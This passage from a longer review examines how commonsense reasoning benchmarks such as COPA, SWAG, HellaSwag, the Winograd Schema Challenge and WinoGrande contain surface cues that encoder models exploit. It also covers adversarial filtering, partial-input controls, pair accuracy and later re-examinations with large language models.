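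On argument comprehension, BERT's accuracy fell to about 50% once Niven and Kao balanced the cues. Kavumba and colleagues suggest two reasons why this did not happen on COPA. The first is that argument comprehension needs more complex reasoning, whereas a system can solve much of COPA by association, as the PMI scores show. The second is that Niven and Kao made their mirrored instances by negating claims, and BERT handles negation poorly.

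The two studies also used different test sets. Niven and Kao tested BERT on balanced items, whereas Kavumba and colleagues balanced only the training data and tested on the original COPA items. A preference for alternatives that are likely regardless of the premise could help on the original items but would not on balanced ones. Kavumba and colleagues do not report how a model trained on Balanced COPA performs on new mirrored items, which would allow a closer comparison with Niven and Kao's results.

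Even so, RoBERTa's COPA score was unlikely to collapse when the word cues were removed, because the model was clearly using the premise, which raised its score from 59.6% to 87.7%. On argument comprehension, BERT's median score was less than four points higher with the full input than with the warrants alone.

### Topic similarity

A model can use the premise without understanding causes. The hammer is a better answer than the sock, but the word "hammer" also goes more naturally with "foot" and "broke". Han and Wang tested a BERT-based model that measures only how similar two sentences are. It scored 66.8% on COPA, while fine-tuned BERT-large scored 69.5% in their experiments.

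Balanced COPA does not remove this cue. When the premise changes to the man hiding his feet, the right answer changes to the alternative about the sock, and the alternative that best matches the premise may change too.

In their first experiment, Han and Wang added the premise as a third alternative. "The man broke his toe" cannot be the cause of the man breaking his toe, but no sentence is more similar to the premise. As a control, they instead added a randomly chosen wrong alternative from another item.

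| Model | Two alternatives | With a random third | With the premise as third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and colleagues' system | 70.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| BERT-large | 69.5% | 59.3% | 11.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0% | 86.7% | 71.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6% | 90.8% | 77.9% |

BERT's score of 11.6% is far below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. This resembles the result for science questions, where a RoBERTa model preferred options that repeated the question.

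An obvious objection is that no training item taught the models to give a sentence a low score for repeating the premise. The random control shows that a third option alone is not the problem, but it does not answer this objection because an unrelated sentence, unlike a copy of the premise, resembles the wrong alternatives seen in training. The models score each alternative separately, so adding a third leaves the first two scores unchanged, and BERT still ranks the hammer above the sock as often as before.

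The experiment therefore shows that similarity raises the models' scores when nothing else is wrong with the input, but not how often similarity determines the answer to a normal item. BERT's fall to 59.3% with the random alternative is worrying for a different reason, because in about a tenth of the items BERT preferred a sentence from an unrelated item to the answer it had previously got right. DeBERTa did this in under 1% of the items.

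### Scrambling the question type

The second experiment avoids the unfamiliar third option. Han and Wang put the premise and the alternative in a random order, so that half of the test items kept their question and the other half asked for an effect instead of a cause, or the reverse. In the reversed half, they argue, neither alternative is right, so a model that heeds the question should do no better than chance there. Its expected score is

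$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{normal accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 50\%$$

or 25 points plus half its normal accuracy. The last column estimates how often each model still chose the original answer when the question was reversed, assuming that it kept its normal accuracy on the other half.

| Model | Normal | Expected if it heeds the question | Scrambled | Original answer chosen when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
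| Sasaki and colleagues' system | 70.8% | 60.4% | 61.1% | 51% |
| BERT-large | 69.5% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 79% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0% | 69.0% | 80.2% | 72% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6% | 70.8% | 87.8% | 84% |

BERT did almost as well with the wrong question as with the right one. The other encoders lost some accuracy but still scored 11 to 17 points higher than expected. Only the older system behaved as if it used the question.

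But 50% may be too strict a standard. Suppose the question asks what happened because the man broke his toe, and the options are still the hammer and the sock. Neither is a good answer, but a person forced to choose might well pick the hammer because it has something to do with the injury. Han and Wang did not report how people answer the reversed items. The experiment does show that a model can score high on COPA while mostly ignoring whether the question asks for a cause or an effect, because the wrong alternative is usually neither a cause nor an effect of the premise.

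### BCOPA-CE

For their third test, BCOPA-CE, Han and Wang wrote a new alternative for each of the 500 test premises that answers the opposite question, so that each premise has one cause and one effect. For the premise "The accident was my fault", the cause is "I was absent-minded" and the effect is "I felt guilty". A model must pick the cause in one item and the effect in another, which makes 1,000 items. Both alternatives fit the topic and each is right once, so a model that relies only on similarity or word cues can't score above 50%. People scored 99% to 100% by majority vote.

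| Model | Original training | Balanced COPA | Regularization loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.0% | 69.2% | 83.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 80.5% | 71.4% | 86.7% |
| DeBERTa-large | 72.3% | 69.8% | 86.3% |

After the original training, BERT was close to chance. The others did better, so they must use the order of the sentences to some extent. Han and Wang don't report pair accuracy, but a model with accuracy $A$ must answer both questions correctly for at least $2A - 1$ of the premises. This minimum is 3% for BERT, 46% for RoBERTa, 61% for ALBERT and 45% for DeBERTa.

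DeBERTa was the best of the four models on COPA but scored eight points below ALBERT here. ALBERT may have done better because it was the only one pretrained to tell whether two consecutive segments are in the right order, and causes usually come before effects in a story. Han and Wang did not test this explanation.

Training on Balanced COPA lowered the scores of all four models, though only slightly for BERT. In the first experiment, for every model except DeBERTa, it also widened the gap between scores when the third alternative was random and scores when it was the premise. ALBERT's gap grew the most, from about 15 points to 25. Han and Wang suggest that models learn to rely more on similarity because each pair of alternatives appears twice. The mirrored instances may also contribute because they keep the question the same and change only the premise, so a model can learn to match alternatives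 to premises without attending to the question.

### The regularization loss

To discourage this, Han and Wang added a term to the training loss. For each training item, the model also scores the two alternatives with cause and effect in the reversed order. If those scores are $z_0^r$ and $z_1^r$, the loss is

$$L = 0.99\,L_{CE} + 0.01\,(z_0^r - z_1^r)^2$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual loss for choosing the right alternative. The second term penalises the model for preferring either alternative when the question is reversed. The model can no longer give the hammer a high score merely for being related to a broken toe, because then the hammer would also win in the wrong order.

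This raised accuracy on BCOPA-CE by 6 to 14 points (last column of the table). Some of that gain is expected, since the new term trains the models to attend to order, which BCOPA-CE tests. But the models also improved by 0.6 to 1.6 points on the original test set and by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the hard items, without new training items. If their ordinary scores had come mainly from similarity, penalising it should have lowered those scores.

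### Prompted models and shuffled words

The word cues should matter less if a model is trained on fewer labeled examples. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested this with RoBERTa-large. They phrased each item so that the pretrained masked-word layer could predict the answer, and fine-tuned the model on 8 to 100 examples.

They used the old split into easy and hard items and also made a new one. For the new split, they shuffled the words of each alternative but left the premise intact. For instance, "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still scored 78% on average. They then separated the items that most of these models solved from the rest.

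| Training examples | Old split: easy | Old split: hard | New split: solved when shuffled | New split: the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 82.4% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 84.6% | 80.0% | 87.9% | 54.2% |

On the old split, the gap is under two points with 8 or 32 examples and nearly five points with 100, as expected if models learn the word cues from COPA's labels.

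The gap on the new split is already 27 points with 8 training examples, so most of it can't come from fine-tuning. The paper concludes that RoBERTa relies on cues linking the premise to the alternatives, but that may be too harsh. A person could also guess from "foot his on hammer a dropped he" why a man broke his toe, so solving a shuffled item may take real knowledge about hammers. The second group is also small, about a fifth of the test set, and consists of items that RoBERTa had already failed in another form. A similar RoBERTa model would probably do poorly on them whatever the reason. The 78% does show that most of COPA can be solved without word order in the alternatives.

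### COPA and larger language models

In 2024, Roemmele and Gordon tested eleven general language models on COPA's 500 test items after giving them four solved examples. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 97.6%, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, scored 90.2%. A model cannot learn from four examples that "the" is slightly more common in wrong alternatives. Roemmele and Gordon expected COPA to become outdated soon.

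The models may have seen the test, however. Gordon's official page, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, offers both the development and test sets for download and relies on competitors to behave ethically. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that COPA's source articles date mainly from 2008 and may also be in the models' training text. Memorised answers probably don't fully explain the models' scores. When Roemmele and Gordon asked the same models to write new items, those that scored higher on COPA tended to write more items that people judged valid. Even Llama 2 70B, however, wrote valid items only 46% of the time.

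Cause and effect questions may differ in difficulty for these models. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) found GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B more accurate on COPA's effect questions, and suggests that an event has more possible causes than effects.

Some evidence suggests that newer models also confuse similarity with causation. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) asked 21 models whether one school-textbook statement explains another. When both statements were true, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 85% of the real explanations but rejected only 64% of the false ones. The false explanations that the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 accepted had an average similarity of 0.571, against 0.547 for those it rejected. Liu et al. interpret this as heavy reliance on similarity, but the difference is less than a third of the spread within each group. The comparison is also observational,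 since no experiment changed the similarity while keeping the explanation the same.

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) split 105 COPA effect items into 210 single alternatives and asked people to rate how likely each was on a scale from 0 to 100. After a drought, for example, crops may perish, but the water may also become contaminated. People gave many ratings in the middle of the scale. Eight recent reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, mostly agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely effects but rarely gave medium ratings. A model only needs to rank the two alternatives to answer a COPA item correctly, so it can get a near-perfect score even if it estimates the likelihood of each one poorly.

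Newer tests are designed to include the distractors that COPA lacks. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires systems to identify the direct causes of news events, with four options and about 20 documents per topic. Some wrong options share names or keywords with the event, and others happened after it, so systems should need more than topic similarity and should have to account for the order of events. The best system, built around a large language model, scored 0.95 on a scale that gives half credit for incomplete answers, while a system based on DeBERTa scored 0.73.

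## SWAG and HellaSwag: choosing how a scene continues

People wrote the wrong answers in ComVE and COPA, and their habits in writing them can become surface cues. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this in *SWAG* by having a language model write the wrong answers and keeping those that simple classifiers could not tell from real ones. Using a model also let them build a much larger benchmark, with 113,000 items.

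Each SWAG item comes from two consecutive captions of a video or film. The model is given the first caption and the subject of the second, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and chooses from four endings. The right ending is the rest of the real caption, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". One of the wrong endings is "is in the crowd, watching the dancers".

### The filtering loop

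Zellers and colleagues trained a small language model on books and then on video captions, and used it to write 1,023 different endings for each context. These tended to use words that suited the topic but often made little physical sense, as a wrong answer should. They also had stylistic quirks that a classifier could learn. To remove those, the researchers used a procedure they called adversarial filtering. It starts with nine of the generated endings as the wrong answers for each context, then repeats three steps:

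1. Split the items at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and train a classifier (the filter) on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
2. In each test item, find the generated endings that the filter scores below the real one. These are the easy ones.
3. Replace two of the easy endings with unused ones from the 1,023 that the filter scores higher.

Suppose the generated endings often repeat a word. The filter will learn to score those endings low, and the loop will replace them with endings that don't repeat words. The next filter then has to rely on some other difference. Because the random split changes every time, the items end up hard no matter which of them a model trains on. The filter's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance.

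The filter combined four simple classifiers that used features such as sentence length, how predictable the words were, which words appeared and the order of common words. The researchers kept the filter simple so that it would remove differences in style without removing differences in sense. For example, riding a horse using a hose is implausible in any context, and the filter was not meant to remove that kind of difference.

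Finally, crowdworkers saw each real ending mixed with five generated ones. If a worker ranked the real ending first or second, it became the right answer, and the generated endings that the worker had called neither best nor gibberish became the wrong answers.

The best system in the SWAG paper used ELMo, an earlier kind of pretrained word vector, and scored 59.2%. Another ELMo system, given only the endings, scored about 43%, where guessing would give 25%. Zellers and colleagues warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain".

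### Why BERT did so well on SWAG

SWAG appeared in August 2018. By October, Devlin and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT-large on it and reached 86.3% on the test set. The model scored the context paired with each of the four endings and chose the ending with the highest score. Five people voting together had scored 88%, but on only 100 items, so their score has a margin of error of about six points, and BERT's score falls within it.

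Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, set out to explain this. They trained and tested BERT-large on altered versions of SWAG:

| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Context, and endings with their words shuffled | above about 77% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |
| (Guessing) | 25.0% |

BERT beat guessing by 62 points with the full input and by 50 without the context, so it kept about four fifths of its margin when the context was removed. In a separate experiment, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, found that BERT scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it, again keeping about four fifths of its margin over guessing. They took the 10.9-point difference as a sign that BERT had some understanding of the scene.

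Some of the 74.8% may come from knowledge rather than style, since a person who saw only the endings could also reject the one about the horse and the hose. When crowdworkers explained why a real ending was better than a wrong one that the ELMo system had preferred, about a third of their reasons were that the wrong ending was malformed or was implausible whatever the context. Neither paper reports human accuracy on the endings alone. Knowledge is a less likely explanation for the 60.4% on shuffled endings, although a few absurd combinations of words would still be recognisable.

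The HellaSwag paper also reports how BERT's accuracy changed with the number of training examples. BERT passed 59% with only 64 examples, a score the best ELMo system had needed the whole training set to reach. But BERT needed more than 16,000 examples to approach human accuracy. The paper concludes that models like BERT are "rapid surface learners", which pick up the style of a particular dataset during fine-tuning. The learning curve fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because thousands of captions could also teach a model how filmed scenes usually unfold.

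As a better test, the researchers changed the language model that generated the wrong endings. They ran the filtering loop again on video captions, with BERT-large as the filter. With endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, however many endings the loop replaced. With endings from GPT, a much stronger language model, it dropped below 30%. BERT could evidently still distinguish the SWAG model's endings from real ones after the loop had removed the easiest to detect.

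### How HellaSwag was harder

HellaSwag has 70,000 items, with wrong endings generated by GPT and filtered using BERT-large. Some contexts are video captions from ActivityNet, one of SWAG's two sources. The others come from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and have longer endings. In one WikiHow item, a wrong ending is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
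|---|---|---|
| Best ELMo system | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| BERT-large | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| People (five votes) | 88.0% | 95.6% |

People did better on HellaSwag than on SWAG, so BERT's fall of 39 points can't be put down to ambiguous items. This took a lot of human checking, though. Before the checks, many of GPT's endings to the video captions were perfectly reasonable:

| Source | BERT-large before checks | BERT-large after | People before | People after |
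|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 25.5% | 51.7% | 60% | 94.0% |
| WikiHow | 41.1% | 45.0% | 93.5% | 96.5% |

On ActivityNet, BERT's accuracy doubled after workers replaced the realistic endings. So part of the drop below 30% in the earlier experiment probably happened because some of the endings GPT wrote were not wrong. The WikiHow results are more convincing, because people did well on those items from the start and BERT did not.

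The researchers also trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on the other. After training on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag itself, and only 28% on the WikiHow part. This suggests that BERT learned little from SWAG that was useful elsewhere, though how-to articles are also very different from video captions. When trained on HellaSwag and tested on SWAG, BERT scored 15 points less than after training on SWAG itself, but it still scored 69% on SWAG's film descriptions, a kind of text that HellaSwag doesn't contain. That score doesn't necessarily reflect commonsense, because a model that has learned to spot GPT's writing may also find a cruder language model's writing easy to spot.

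### Does filtering against a model make a better test?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Filtering can remove easy cues, but it can also remove items that test skills the filter model already has. A new model may then score higher just because its mistakes differ from the filter model's, since the items it would get wrong may have been removed.

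HellaSwag is more open to this objection than SWAG. If a generated ending has John putting an elephant into the fridge and BERT rejects it because of the elephant's size, the loop throws it out, just as it would if BERT had rejected it for a repeated word. SWAG's simple filter had little access to that sort of knowledge, but BERT may have had some. BERT's 47.3% on HellaSwag was therefore measured after the loop had removed many of the endings it could reject, whether through commonsense or surface cues, so the score does not estimate how much commonsense BERT has.

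In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They point out that the items were hard for every model they tried, and that BERT-large still did best even though it had been the filter. They also built versions of the WikiHow part with weaker filters. With BERT-base as the filter, BERT-large scored 63%, well below human accuracy, so a model could not solve the task just by being three times the size of the filter. They think that whenever models solve a benchmark, researchers should build another in the same format, using the best models available for writing and filtering the wrong endings, and call the task itself solved only when this no longer produces a hard benchmark.

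These replies show that other models had difficulty too, but some of the difficulty was specific to BERT-large. It scored 63% when BERT-base was the filter and about 41% when BERT-large itself was. Most of the other models were also weaker than BERT to begin with. BERT-base, which is about the same size as GPT, beat it by three or four points on SWAG but trailed it by about one point on HellaSwag, where a BERT model was the filter.

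Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the objection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) with 18 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They used each model in turn to filter the evaluation sets of four other benchmarks, two of them about commonsense. They filtered with AFLite, a lighter form of SWAG's filtering introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019). AFLite removes items from an existing dataset instead of rewriting them (*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, 2020).

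Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly all the models, which supports the HellaSwag team. But a model used as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, though stronger models still tended to rank higher on the two commonsense benchmarks. On the two inference datasets, for which the researchers had individual people's labels, filtering favoured items on which people disagreed. HellaSwag's human checks should have limited the number of such items, but they could not remove the bias against BERT.

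### Later re-examinations

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test without context on HellaSwag. It used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and smaller models of the same kind, all without fine-tuning. Each model's answer was the ending whose words it assigned the highest average probability.

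| Parameters | Endings only | With context | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8% | 28.0% | 2.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2% | 56.7% | 13.5 |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4% | 69.5% | 19.1 |
| 280 billion | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 |

Without the context, the smallest model scored near chance, but Gopher scored 32 points above chance. The filtering had left differences between real and generated endings that BERT could not detect but larger models could. These models were not trained on HellaSwag's labels, so they must have assigned higher probability to the real endings as text alone. Context also improved accuracy more for larger models, so their advantage did not come only from recognising GPT's style.

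In 2025, the dataset itself came under closer scrutiny. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 validation items, telling it which answer was supposed to be right. Claude marked:

| Problem | Share of items |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5% |
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% |
| At least one wrong ending is ungrammatical | 39.4% |
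| Another ending is just as good as the right one | 21.1% |
| The right ending is ungrammatical | 6.1% |
| All endings are implausible | 4.1% |
| The answer marked as right is not the best | 3.7% |

The difference between 39.4% and 6.1% matters most for surface cues, even though each item has three wrong endings and one right one. A model could raise its score a lot by avoiding endings with bad grammar.

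Some of the other figures are probably too high. Claude labeled 95.7% of the ActivityNet contexts ungrammatical, perhaps partly because those contexts stop in the middle of a sentence. If a fifth of the items really had a second ending just as good, people would pick the wrong one in about half of those and score 90% at most, but they scored over 95%. Edwin Chen had earlier checked 300 items and found errors in 36%, a result Chizhov and colleagues cite.

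They then removed the context from the items, and on average 68% of a model's answers stayed the same. Replacing the context with filler text ("Lorem ipsum") had a similar effect. They conclude that HellaSwag doesn't measure commonsense reasoning accurately and that people should stop using it in its current state.

A model can use the context and still choose the ending it would have chosen without it, so the 68% is not the share of items on which models ignore the context. When the researchers ranked endings by probability, Qwen 2.5 32B gave the same answer with and without the context 71% of the time, but its accuracy rose from about 62% without the context to 84% with it. Even a perfect model would give the same answer 62% of the time if it could guess 62% of the answers from the endings alone. Although the endings give away far too many answers, the context still matters, since adding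 it turned a wrong answer from Qwen into a right one in 24% of items and did the reverse in 2%.

Models may also recognise the right endings because they have memorised them, since the validation set has been public for years. Chizhov and colleagues think memorisation is not the main reason, because models also repeat their wrong answers without the context. This argument is good for the small models but weaker for Qwen 32B, which repeated a wrong answer in only 3% of items when asked to choose from a list of the four endings. The Gopher results are better evidence here, because Gopher's developers had filtered its training text to remove documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks.

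Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of 1,525 items, or 15% of the validation set. Small models scored lower on it than on HellaSwag, while larger ones scored higher. Without the context, the small models scored below chance, partly because the researchers had discarded every item that at least seven of their ten models could answer from the endings alone. GoldenSwag is thus also filtered against particular models, and a new model may use cues that those ten missed.

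### Where scores stand now

In 2019, the HellaSwag team estimated by extrapolating from the models of the time that reaching human accuracy would take 100,000 years of pretraining on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. GPT-4 reached around 95% in 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HellaSwag Benchmark*. By 2025 a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored 92% in Chizhov and colleagues' tests. There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026, and such scores would be of little use. If the 3.7% of items that Claude thought mislabelled really are, a model that always chose the best ending would score about 96%.

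Newer work therefore changes the questions. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) tested 41 language models on 11,200 items in English and Chinese, using seven kinds of reworded question, and found the models "far from robust". However, Epoch AI's *HellaSwag*, an undated page in a collection of benchmark descriptions, still describes the original benchmark as resisting shallow heuristics "by construction". That was true of the heuristics available to BERT in 2019, but Gopher could choose the right ending more than half the time without seeing the scene.

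## Winograd schemas and Com2Sense: getting both sentences of a pair right

A filter removes only the cues it can detect. Another approach is to write items in matched pairs, so that a word pointing to the right answer in one item points to the wrong answer in the other. Niven and Kao added such pairs to an existing test, whereas Winograd schemas and Com2Sense used them from the start.

A model that rejects every sentence containing "elephant" gets one sentence of a mirrored pair right, so it scores one out of two under ordinary scoring and zero under pair accuracy. Guessing at random on each sentence gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs right. A model that gets 75% of sentences right, with independent errors, gets 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of pairs right.

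Errors within a pair are rarely independent. If $A$ is a model's ordinary accuracy and $P$ its pair accuracy, then

$$\text{one right} = 2(A - P), \qquad \text{both wrong} = 1 - 2A + P$$

With $A$ at 75%, $P$ can range from 50%, if every error falls in a different pair, to 75%, if the errors always fall on both items of a pair. When the two items have opposite correct answers, a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer to both.

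Chance accuracy on pairs is therefore not always 25%. A model that guesses gets 0% of pairs right if it always gives both sentences the same answer, and 50% if it always gives them different answers, in random order. It is safer to compare the number of pairs a model gets entirely right with the number it gets entirely wrong, since the two should be about equal for a model with no relevant knowledge and no useful cue.

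### Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011, has 273 items written by experts. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The two versions are called twins, and the word that changes is the special word. Trophies and suitcases can both be large, so the special word should not give the answer away by itself, but in some items it does. For example, in an item about a man with broken ankles walking with crutches, "unnecessary" goes more naturally with crutches than with ankles. Trichelair and colleagues marked 37 of the 273 items as solvable by association.

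By 2019, models had reached about 90% on a version of WSC. In response, *WinoGrande* introduced a much larger set, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Crowdworkers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twin sentences. To discourage repetition, they had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article in each pair. Three other workers then checked every sentence, and *WinoGrande* kept the 68% that at least two of them answered correctly, found unambiguous and could not solve from the words around the blank alone.

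The team then applied the filter, AFLite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the sentences, set those aside, and used the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a vector. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen vectors, and used each one to predict the answers for the rest. A sentence qualified for removal if at least 75% of its predictions were right. The team removed the 500 qualifying sentences with the highest share of right predictions and repeated the procedure until fewer than 500 qualified. This left 12,282 sentences.

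In one pair that the filter caught, a monkey plays with some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" either exciting or dull. "Them" refers to the balls if the word is "exciting" and to the blocks if it is "dull". A model can solve both sentences by matching words of the same sentiment. Pair accuracy doesn't penalise this rule, because the cue changes with the answer. But whether this is only a surface cue is debatable, since knowing that animals play with what excites them is also commonsense.

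The filter worked on single sentences, so it often removed one twin and kept the other. The *WinoGrande* paper says that about a third of the remaining sentences have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says slightly more than half. In the development set, only 568 of 1,267 sentences still have a twin, which fits the higher figure. When a sentence loses its twin, its words are no longer balanced.

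After training on 40,938 sentences, including those the filter had rejected, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and BERT 64.9% on the filtered test set, while people scored 94.0%. Both models scored close to 50% when they saw only the words around the blank.

### Checking the twins for leftover cues

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, argued that ordinary accuracy overstates progress on these tests. They proposed scoring each group of related items by its worst member:

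$$\text{group score} = \min_j f(x_j)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the model's score on item $j$. For twins with right-or-wrong answers, this is pair accuracy.

They also ran two versions of the partial-input test on a RoBERTa-large trained on WinoGrande. The first removed the two candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The second kept only the clause containing the pronoun, "because it is too large".

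| Test set | Input | Single sentences | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | full | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| WSC | no candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| WSC | part of the sentence | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WSC without the 37 associative items | full | 89.5% | 79.1% |
| WSC without the 37 associative items | no candidates | 58.1% | 34.4% |
| WSC without the 37 associative items | part of the sentence | 59.9% | 25.0% |
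| WinoGrande development set | full | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande development set | no candidates | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande development set | part of the sentence | 53.1% | 22.3% |

With the full input, RoBERTa changed its answer between WinoGrande twins in 74% of pairs, and about four out of five of those changes were correct. A model that preferred one candidate regardless of the special word would have given the same answer for both twins.

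The WinoGrande figures cover only sentences with a twin. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole development set, which implies about 84% on the sentences that had lost their twins. Elazar and colleagues suspect that these easier sentences contain cues.

They conclude that WSC contains many cues and WinoGrande far fewer. WinoGrande's 31.1% is about 2.3 standard errors above the 25% expected by chance, so it probably still contains some cues. However, knowledge may explain part of the above-chance score on WSC. The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, and a person given those options could guess which one "doesn't fit into" the other. The researchers expected people to fail at this but did not test them. Memory may also contribute, because the trophy sentence appears on many websites, including some in the web archive from which RoBERTa's developers drew training text.

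RoBERTa doesn't seem to need these cues to score well. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the pretrained masked-word layer as the output layer, pair accuracy on WSC fell to 29.8% without the candidates and 22.3% with only part of the sentence. Accuracy with the full input was 80.9%, slightly higher than before.

### Is commonsense too varied for a training set to teach?

Solving a WSC item about a ball crashing through a table requires knowing that steel is strong. A model could learn this from a WinoGrande training item that describes a steel property as harder than a wooden one, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam from that item. Elazar and colleagues argue that there are far too many such facts for any training set to cover. They think models should learn only the format of the task from training data, and that researchers should measure commonsense before fine-tuning.

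They did this by replacing the pronoun with the right answer and masking the special word, as in "because the trophy is too ___". The model had to give "large" a higher probability than "small", and the reverse for the suitcase. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model, not fine-tuned | WSC, single | WSC, both right | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, both right | WinoGrande, both wrong |
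|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.5% | 15.2% | 53.1% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| BERT-large | 61.4% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 63.0% | 27.2% | 56.3% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 55.4% | 13.0% | 52.8% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 20.8% | 3.5% |

On WinoGrande, ALBERT-xxlarge got both sentences of a pair right six times as often as it got both wrong. The reported percentages fit a test of 144 pairs, which would mean 30 pairs with both right and 5 with both wrong, and chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the models "perform randomly", which they drew because every model scored below 25% on pairs.

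The scores are low because the models chose the same special word for both twins in 76% to 90% of pairs. If "large" is a more common word than "small", a model can prefer it in both sentences and still prefer it more strongly for the trophy. Pair accuracy does not measure that difference.

The researchers also trained the large versions on increasing amounts of WinoGrande data. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then pair accuracy, averaged over three runs.

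| Training sentences | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 / 8.7 | 56.4 / 16.6 | 55.6 / 17.2 |
| 500 | 49.3 / 12.4 | 49.7 / 14.2 | 60.1 / 32.4 |
| 2,000 | 51.4 / 22.3 | 49.7 / 16.4 | 62.9 / 53.3 |
| 8,000 | 48.3 / 29.3 | 50.4 / 39.3 | 67.4 / 55.4 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 / 39.3 | 60.4 / 53.1 | 76.8 / 64.2 |

BERT's pair accuracy more than quadrupled, but its ordinary accuracy never rose above 55%. It had mainly learned to give the two sentences of a pair different answers, and it often got them the wrong way round. ALBERT's pair accuracy tripled with the first 2,000 sentences, and its ordinary accuracy also rose, though more gradually.

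Elazar and colleagues conclude from the slow gains that large training sets are an inefficient way to teach commonsense, and that much of what the models show is learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with their premise. If 16,000 sentences cannot cover the facts in the test, ALBERT's gain of 21 points must come largely from cues or from facts it already had. The researchers found few cues in WinoGrande, though they ran their controls on RoBERTa, not ALBERT. The same 16,000 sentences did almost nothing for BERT's ordinary accuracy, so the difference between the two models must come from the encoders. In discussing ALBERT's early rise, the researchers allow that a model may already encode the fact that steel is hard, and that training may teach it to use that fact in a comparison.

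A footnote in the *WinoGrande* paper complicates this explanation. BERT and RoBERTa both stayed at chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered training sentences, but RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 sentences from the unfiltered set. If training taught only the format, the filtered sentences should have raised scores too. The easier sentences in the unfiltered set may contain cues that the filter failed to remove from the test set, or they may be simple enough for a model to learn the task from.

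The shape of the curves also depends on the training settings. Elazar and colleagues used one fixed setting, and RoBERTa was still at 50% with 4,000 sentences. The WinoGrande team tried several settings and got 67.6% with 2,558 sentences. RoBERTa's flat start is therefore probably due more to failed training runs than to a lack of commonsense.

### Dual test cases

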